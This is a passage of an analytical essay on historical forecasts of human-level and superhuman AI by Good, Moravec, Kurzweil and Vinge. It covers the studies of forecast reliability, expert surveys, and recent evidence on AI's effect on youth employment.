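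Moravec's original forecast was bolder than he later recalled. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in 1976 and revised in 1978, he estimated that computers fell short of human equivalence by a factor of a million. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and ten times cheaper again in the next five. A million dollars would then buy as much computing as a billion had. He wrote that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade", and he did not make that date conditional on an Apollo programme.

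In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec reached a different date by analogy with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach "dumb vertebrates", and 300 million more to reach humans. Engineers had electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. If thirty years of engineering achieved as much as 300 million years of evolution, "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010". The argument is weak because he chose the milestones himself, but it gives a date for machine intelligence itself, not only for the hardware.

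Moravec's most precise forecast is in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that matching a person would require 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the cheaper machine as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

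In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec also predicted when machines would reach successive levels of intelligence. He expected simple household and factory robots in 2000–2010, robots that learn in 2010–2020, and robots that rehearse tasks in a mental model of the world in 2020–2030. In 2030–2040, engineers would combine those robots with reasoning programs to make machines with "most of the abilities of a human being". From about 2050, such robots could replace people in every essential task. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

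Moravec kept to the same forecast from 1999 to 2009. In 1999 he wrote that closing the gap between computers and brains would take "30 or 40 years", and in 2009 he wrote that it would take another 20 or 30, so both estimates point to 2029–2039. Grace (2015), who studies AI forecasts, described him as having lengthened his prediction by 2009. The 2009 estimate is later than the one in his 1998 paper, where he expected affordable machines to match the brain in the 2020s, but he had already made that change by 1999.

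Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's date for hardware parity slipped from about 1984 to about 2030. Disappointing hardware explains little of this. His estimate of the brain rose from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the price he allowed for the machine fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000. Taking $3 billion for the first price, the target became about 8.5 orders of magnitude harder to reach. He reckoned that computing became ten times cheaper every five years, so

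8.5 orders × 5 years ≈ 42 years,

which accounts for nearly all of the 46-year slip. About 32 of the 42 years come from the lower price and ten from the larger brain.

Moravec was wrong to conclude in the 1980s that nobody would ever spend on AI the sum he had in mind in 1974, about $3 billion. In 2024, xAI put 100,000 chips in one data centre, which cost about that much at roughly $30,000 a chip. Spending on that scale took fifty years and came from companies instead of a government.

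### Kurzweil: 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil built machines that read printed text aloud before he took up forecasting. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil narrowed the range to 2029, and he has kept to that date.

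Kurzweil has also published dates for hardware, which are easy to mistake for dates for AI. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, gives 2023, 2049 and 2059 as his forecasts from 2001, but in his essay of that year, "The Law of Accelerating Returns", these dates are for the price of computing. He expected the computing power of one human brain to cost $1,000 by 2023, and that of all human brains to cost $1,000 by 2049 and one cent by 2059.

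The 2045 date comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and rests on similar arithmetic. Kurzweil credited each brain with 10¹⁶ operations per second and rounded the population up to 10¹⁰ people, so all human brains together come to 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he reckoned, $1,000 would buy that much computing. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on it, which is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines would have

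10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵ operations per second,

or a billion times the capacity of the whole human race. He called this the Singularity. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, judged the date to be largely an extrapolation from hardware. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that it would not happen by 2045, because understanding of the brain and of software does not improve on the same curve as chips.

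Kurzweil's forecast puts the first intellect greater than a human's in 2029 or a little later, which is almost the same as the end of Vinge's window. He argued in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence would soon surpass people, because it would combine their strengths with a computer's speed, memory and ability to share knowledge. Both men used the word "Singularity", so people often say that Kurzweil expected it fifteen years later than Vinge, but Kurzweil's date of 2045 is for a later event.

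Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and his more recent definition of AGI brings him even closer to Vinge. In a June 2024 interview with the Guardian, he described AGI as AI that does everything any human can do, but better, and said it would arrive by 2029, an estimate he called conservative. He allowed that AI might need a few more years to surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

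### The dates side by side

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date | Lead time in years | Stated confidence | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | 13–30 | "Odds on" within 100 years | Personal guess | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 | "For what it is worth" | Personal guess | Missed |
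| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Up to 35 | "More probable than not" | Judgement | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 14–34 | ± 10 years | Judgement | Missed |
| Moravec, 1974 | Hardware parity (10¹² operations per second) | About 1984 | 10 | Only with an Apollo-scale effort | Price of transistors | Nobody made the effort |
| Moravec, late 1970s | The same, in a supercomputer | Late 1990s | 20 | Only with a weapons-lab effort | Price of computing | Speed reached in 1997 |
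| Moravec, 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 | 32 | "We ought to have" | Analogy with evolution | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | 22 | If the trend continued | Price of computing | Reached by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same for $1,000 | By 2030 | 42 | If the trend continued | Price of computing | Reached by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots with most human abilities | 2030–2040 | 39–49 | None given | Hardware, analogy with animals | Open |
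| Moravec, 1999 | Mobile robot with human intellect | By 2040 | 41 | "I believe" | Hardware, experience with robots | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2020–2070 | 30–80 | Wide range | Trends in computing | Passed in short tests |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Would be "surprised" otherwise | Hardware, then time for software | Open for four more years |
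| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines routinely pass valid Turing tests | 2029 | 30 | Firm | Hardware and study of the brain | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A billionfold increase in intelligence | 2045 | 40 | Firm | Price of computing | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | AGI better than people at everything | By 2029 | 5 | "Conservative" | Computing and recent AI | Open |

The dates in this table refer to different events, so sorting by date would not show who was the most optimistic. Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the human brain's computing power before 2010, but he expected robots with most human abilities only in 2030–2040, at least twenty years later. His 2010 date is not comparable with Vinge's 2030 because it refers to hardware rather than superhuman intelligence.

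Moravec's version of human-level AI is also the hardest to achieve, because it needs a body. He thought that reasoning was much easier for machines than seeing and moving, since perception had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over perhaps 100,000. A program that outperformed every scientist but could not find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen might satisfy Vinge's 1993 definition, but it would not meet Moravec's standard.

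Passing the Turing test is neither necessary nor sufficient for Vinge's event. A machine can pass without being better than people at anything except conversation, and a superhuman machine could fail if it didn't hide how fast it calculates and how much it knows. Kurzweil made merging with machines central to his forecast for 2045, whereas Vinge treated intimate interfaces as one of four routes and did not require any particular one.

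### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

Confusing these events caused a public argument in December 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI-safety institute MIRI, published an essay called "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". It opens with an invented 1988 conversation in which Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky used the missed date against everyone who forecasts AI by measuring the brain, including Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2020.

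According to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki entry based on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Moravec got the hardware almost exactly right, but human-level AI still did not appear in 2010. Cotra could answer that he had overlooked the computing needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic, because a brain and an AI may use computing so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to infer much about the amount the other needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

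Several readers objected that Moravec had never made the prediction. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, defended Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, agreed and called the charge against Moravec uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced it to the sentence on the $10 million supercomputer, which is about hardware. Based on the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

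Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the "AI 2027" scenario, checked Moravec's 1988 book after another reader claimed that it predicted human-level machines for 2028. He found a forecast of human-equivalent computing in a personal computer in forty years, and a passage on the robot that "will work alongside us in half a century", or by 2038. That robot would reason far better than people, and its sight and movement would be roughly as good as theirs. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument over the following decade, as his earlier prediction came to look less likely. That could explain a later date in Moravec's 1998 paper, but not one in the 1988 book.

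The objectors were right about *Mind Children*, which gives 2010 as a date for hardware. *Timeline of AI timelines* invites the same misreading by listing 2010 as Moravec's 1988 forecast. But Moravec did write in a 1978 essay that truly smart machines ought to exist by 2010, and he was wrong. None of the replies described here mentions that essay. Yudkowsky could have cited it as a failed forecast, although Moravec had based it on the pace of evolution, not on a hardware curve.

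Yudkowsky's deeper objection dates back to at least May 1976, when somebody at Stanford, probably John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file, wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. The commenter saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase. That concession has held up better than either side's main claim. Hardware alone did not produce intelligent machines in 2010, and the methods that worked later needed a great deal of computing power.

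### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil is the only one of the four who has bet money on his date. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. Each man put up $10,000, and the winner's chosen charity receives the $20,000.

Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, and that a machine could not pick these up by reading. Kurzweil expected researchers to work out how the brain functions and copy it into ever faster computers. Both men were wrong about how machines would learn to converse, since the leading systems learned mainly from text, without anyone first working out how the brain does it.

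They agreed on a demanding test. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece by typed messages, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer must then do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Machines have already passed much shorter tests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the program to play a particular character. These results do not settle the bet, which runs until the end of 2029, because a determined judge with two hours can return to earlier answers,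 set puzzles and look for the habits of a known model. Kurzweil could also lose if a machine is capable of passing but nobody stages the test in time.

### Who has done best so far?

On hardware, Moravec has the best record. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second, so his $10 million forecast came true about six years early. In November 2020 Microsoft began selling the Xbox Series X, a $499 games console with a peak of 12 trillion operations per second, ten years ahead of his date for the $1,000 computer. Kurzweil's forecast was higher and did not come true. He expected 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 by 2023, but a graphics card at about that price reached less than a tenth of that, even in low-precision arithmetic.

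Moravec's forecast for robots has fared much worse. He expected that by 2010 people could buy human-sized robots with lizard-like minds that could do almost any simple chore. Households that year could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, which he had predicted as the step before. He also expected robotics to be the fastest way to the hardest parts of intelligence, including common sense, but language models acquired much of their common sense from text.

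Kurzweil has done best on the Turing test, since only he forecast it and AI systems passed short versions four years before his date. On superhuman intelligence, Good was clearly wrong, and Vinge has done better than him because he ruled out the years before 2005. Vinge's success so far is modest, because his window is 25 years wide and most of it has passed without the event. Kurzweil took a larger risk by naming a single year, and he deserves more credit than Vinge if that year proves right.

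The remaining forecasts will soon differ in accuracy. If someone builds a superhuman intelligence in 2028, Vinge will have been right, Kurzweil almost exactly right, and Moravec a few years too cautious. If it takes until 2036, Vinge will have missed and Kurzweil will have been about seven years early. Moravec will have come closest, although critics have mocked his dates the most.

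## Was there reason to trust such a forecast when it was made?

In 1993 a reader could judge Vinge's forecast only by how well people had predicted AI's arrival in the past and by whether his argument was sound. Sceptics have long suspected that forecasters always put AI a few decades away, that they place it within their own lifetimes, and that experts predict it no better than anyone else. Researchers later tested all three suspicions on collections of old forecasts.

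### Always a few decades away

Vinge had heard this complaint from Charles Platt, so he gave years instead of a waiting time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the complaint on a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, gathered for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and rounding down. If a forecaster dated only a superhuman or a partial AI, he used that date uncorrected.

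The 95 forecasts often differed by fifty years, but 34 of them predicted AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Fifteen had already failed by 2012, and they had predicted waits similar to those in the newer forecasts. The usual explanation is that such a date suits the forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can refute it during that stage of the forecaster's career.

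Vinge's forecast falls in this cluster because Armstrong's rule reduces his range of 2005–2030 to a single year, 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote in 1993. By the same rule, his forecast would have counted as wrong at the end of 2017, thirteen years before his window closes, so the rule is harsh on forecasters who give wide ranges.

Platt's history was also oversimplified, because enthusiasts made their promise in the 1960s and then mostly stopped making it. Muehlhauser concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered how such forecasts had failed. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs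 that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer power, as Vinge did.

Some of the famous failed forecasts are doubtful too. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He vehemently denied saying it.

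AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the collection, which left 65 forecasts. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the year of a forecast has a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of years it looks ahead. Six forecasts from before 1980 all gave a wait below the overall median of 30 years, which had a (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, probability of happening by chance. Apart from these, forecasts made before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, which suggests that forecasters learned little from the passing of time. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts found only weak evidence that forecasters deliberately pick a fixed number of years ahead.

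It can also be rational to keep forecasting that a breakthrough is the same number of years away. Suppose it has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, whatever happened before. The date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived is then always about 0.69/*h* years away. If *h* is 3%, that date is 23 years away in 1963, and still 23 years away in 1993 if the breakthrough hasn't come.

Vinge could not have used this defence, because he tied his date to a hardware trend that advanced every year. He also did not need it, because he gave the same years in 2010 as in 1993, by which time the end of his window was 17 years closer.

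### Within the forecaster's lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The dates they gave tended to fall around their seventieth birthdays. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope in people who wrote about other technologies. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned these hunches into the "Maes–Garreau law", that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly admitted he had not researched it widely.

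Vinge turned 61 in 2005 and would have turned 86 in 2030, so the law fits the early and middle parts of his window well but the end poorly.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version of the Maes-Garreau law, in which people expect AI at the end of their lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of it. An even spread over the sixty years they plotted would put about 17% in that range. The correlation between age and predicted wait is stronger evidence against the law. If people predicted AI for their own old age, older people would predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of practically zero (−0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

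Wishful thinking could still have influenced Vinge himself, as he acknowledged in a 1998 reply to critics. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and he thought that any thinker who denied such a bias was self-deceiving. He also noted that it is persuasive to call something both good and inevitable, and that many successful ideologies had done so whether or not their claims were true.

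But Vinge thought the Singularity might destroy humanity, and someone who only hoped for salvation would probably have left that out.

### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, and repeated this in a second paper two years later. The claim was wrong, or at least they had not shown it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column marking predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further argument, as a list of experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts, because they gave reasons for some predictions and not for others. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake and credited the open data for its discovery.

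Armstrong then redid the comparison with the forecasters sorted by occupation. The table combines his figures, which Grace published, with medians from AI Impacts.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date in forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
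| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ by decades, though the last column covers only 41 people, six of them futurists. The differences do not show that anyone is skilled at forecasting. AGI researchers may know more than their colleagues, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out.

The futurists are the relevant group for Vinge. The eight who made forecasts before 2000 had a median of 2031, one year after his window ends. That agreement means little, because many of them knew one another. Muehlhauser traced 18 of the 65 forecasts to a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and another 23 to one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who built the collection worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. Muehlhauser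 advised against drawing strong conclusions from the collection's patterns, and that advice also applies to the tests of the receding horizon and of Maes–Garreau.

The spreadsheet error does not affect the theoretical case against trusting experts' forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive makes one judgement about a machine nobody has seen and may wait decades to learn whether it was right. Armstrong and Sotala added that people are fairly good at predicting progress that comes from steady effort and very bad at predicting progress that depends on insight. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved.

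Vinge's argument depended on progress in both hardware and software. He could reasonably extrapolate hardware speeds because they rose with steady effort, but the software needed insight, and he never estimated how long that would take. This omission is the weakest point in his date, and a reader could have noticed it in 1993.

A reader at the time could not have learned much from the forecaster's credentials. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where artificial intelligence got its name, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965. The scientists should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. The paper's more useful lesson is that models tend to predict better than judgement alone.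 This is a reason to trust Vinge's forecast more than Good's, which was simply a guess, but it applies only to the hardware half of Vinge's argument.

### The 1998 symposium

Hanson (1998), an economist, invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He wanted a closer examination than the usual loose conversations about the Singularity. Thirteen sent comments, including Nick Bostrom, Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good and Moravec were invited but did not contribute.

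Most people doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, but Vinge noticed that the critics at the symposium mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He retreated to a milder version, in which progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Neither the criticism nor his retreat affects the date he forecast.

Hanson objected on economic grounds to the idea of runaway progress. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder to get than the last. Engineers had used ever better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's Law. He also distinguished a richer economy from a faster-growing one. If superhuman minds doubled what the world could produce, the gain would equal about 23 years of growth at 3% a year and transform many lives, but the economy could then go back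 to growing at 3%.

In a follow-up post, Hanson called timing the central issue. Most people would grant that superhuman machines might appear and remake the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few decades. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's reason was that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. History didn't seem to support that. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers became vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress.

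The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy, it might double every two years, which is still slower than Vinge seemed to expect. Even that would be unusually fast growth, about 41% a year.

Vinge repeated his analogy with evolution but offered no economic model in return. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not elaborate on or defend them. The complaint was mostly fair. In summarizing his position, Vinge said only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued "for another few years". When he ranked the possible outcomes that September, he put a very sudden takeoff first, followed by a future in which no Singularity occurs because people never learn to manage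 complex software.

Hanson also estimated a date, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He modelled the world economy as having a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits it. Past trends suggested a switch to the fast mode around 2150. That date is for explosive growth rather than superhuman intelligence, so Hanson and Vinge could both be right.

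Max More raised the objection that bears most directly on Vinge's event. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he saw no reason why it should quickly produce something better. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it, and that the step might take decades or even centuries. If More was right, human-level AI could arrive between 2005 and 2030 without Vinge's event happening by then. But More allowed that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily. On the plain reading of the 1993 paper, that would count as the event, so his objection applies only to the stricter definition that Vinge adopted later.

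### The trouble with extrapolating

Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, addressed the basis of the date more directly. He wrote that people always extrapolate the most exciting trend, which is often the one about to peak. They had done it with population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now doing it with computing. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

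Vinge agreed that people do this. He thought computing was different because it is plausibly connected to building a superhuman mind, which gave an objective reason to track its progress. His reply is a sound explanation of why hardware matters, but it does not show that hardware would keep improving.

Ten years later, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a broader attack in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), published in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum in which Vinge reaffirmed 2030. Nordmann denied that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, most of it in information technology.

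This is a better objection to Kurzweil than to Vinge. Kurzweil argued that technology as a whole was accelerating. Vinge's forecast required only that computers keep improving, and computing was the one field where Nordmann agreed that progress had been remarkable.

Nordmann also complained that believers extended Moore's Law indefinitely, though the engineers who kept it going expected to hit physical limits. Vinge's forecast required the law to hold for only a few decades, and total computing power did keep growing for that long. Armstrong and Sotala found that the law's continuation depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. In 2008, Vinge named catastrophe as the one exception to his forecast.

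Nordmann's most persuasive example was about predicting a whole ability from one measurement. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters a minute. Enthusiasts projected that the rate would reach the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored how much concentration each bit demanded and how little anyone knew about which brain activity corresponds to which thought. Vinge's step from operations per second to a mind has the same gap, and he gave the date in 1993 despite knowing about it.

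### What would a hit be worth?

Vinge's window began 12 years after he spoke and ended 37 years after, so even an ignorant guesser had a fair chance of being right. One simple baseline is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in *n* years of trying, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next *t* years is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *t* + 1).

By 1993 researchers had been trying without success for 37 years, counting from the Dartmouth conference. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of no success by 2005 at 76% (38/50) and by 2030 at 51% (38/75), which leaves about a 25% chance of success between those dates. Assuming instead that the chance of success was the same every year, the window would have had a 36% chance if the median wait from 1993 was 25 years, 25% if it was 50 and 15% if it was 100. No constant yearly chance gives the window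 more than about 39%.

A hit would therefore be modest evidence that Vinge knew something. If he privately gave the window 86%, the higher of the two illustrative figures worked out earlier from his word "surprised", his probability was 3.4 times the 25% from Laplace's rule. A reader who had thought there was a 20% chance that Vinge's view was better than the rule should raise that to about 46% after a hit. A miss would be stronger evidence against him, because its probability was 14% on his view and 75% under the rule. It should lower the same reader's 20% to about 4%.

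Vinge's forecast looks better when compared with those of experts. In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005. AI Impacts lists seven sets of answers from 2005 to about 2012, with medians from 2031 to 2085, all after Vinge's window.

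In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, which is at least as demanding as Vinge's definition. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a 50% chance by 2061, and those surveyed in 2022 by 2060. If superhuman intelligence arrives by 2030, Vinge's 1993 forecast will have been more accurate than those most experts made with up to thirty years more evidence.

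Surveys are a weak standard to beat, though. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, instead of every task, the date for even odds moved from 2047 to 2116. That small change in wording shifted the date by 69 years, almost three times the width of Vinge's window. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Grace herself considers such answers only weak evidence.

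Newer surveys also have problems. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its expert panel gave a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked panellists what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and it corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Entrants in a public contest to predict AI progress in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They were about right on the 2025 benchmark scores, but they had chosen to take part and may have been keener on AI than most researchers.

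AI Impacts found that public forecasters also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who were asked privately in surveys. A reader in 1993 who knew this could have added ten years to the middle of Vinge's window and arrived at 2027, which is still inside it.

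## Have the signs that Vinge said would come first appeared?

Vinge also described what people would notice as the Singularity approached, which makes part of his forecast testable before 2030. In his 1993 essay, he expected automation to reach higher-level jobs and radical ideas to catch on faster. He also said which route looked easiest, how the event would arrive and why nobody could prevent it. Some of these signs are weak evidence. Automation, for example, would also advance if computers kept improving but never became superhuman.

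### Jobs

Vinge wrote that "we will see automation replacing higher and higher level jobs". Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design already did much of the drudgery in 1993. He expected truly productive work to become the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", until "true technological unemployment" arrived. Economists use the term "technological unemployment" for joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than the economy finds new work for them.

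The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the monthly payrolls of a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

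Young workers did worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth that young workers missed, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

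Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reported research suggesting that working from home weakens firms' incentives to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after accounting for remote work and after excluding technology firms. But the gap shrank when they controlled for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They do not claim that their figures show what caused the gap.

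French data show a similar pattern. In the occupations most exposed to AI, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% lower in March 2026 than in November 2022, compared with 7.5% lower in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and economic analysts. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in those occupations and 6% elsewhere, so the fall in hiring overstates the loss of jobs. In *Generative AI*, their summary of the study for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported no significant difference in total employment between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

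The Canadian evidence is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. In November 2026, the agency's study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI had caused the decline (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Bank of Canada economists did find that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019. They attributed the rise to difficulty finding work, because layoffs and resignations had not become more common in those occupations than in others.

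Vinge's first prediction about work has partly come true. AI now does professional tasks that no program could do in 1993, and firms seem to need fewer beginners for some of these tasks, but few whole professions have shrunk. The "elite fraction" he predicted has not appeared, because the experienced workers who are keeping their jobs make up most of the workforce.

True technological unemployment has not arrived. Canada's unemployment rate was 6.7% in October 2026, down from more than 11% when Vinge wrote, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, October 2026* (2026). It could still come. About two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI by early 2026, and firms expected the technology to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to a central-bank survey by Genre and Parpais. But the French Treasury (DG Trésor) considered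 the net effect uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), because higher productivity can also increase the demand for labour.

Low unemployment is only weak evidence against Vinge's date. Firms take years to reorganise work around a new technology, and he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive suddenly, which would leave less time for mass unemployment to build up beforehand.

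### Ideas

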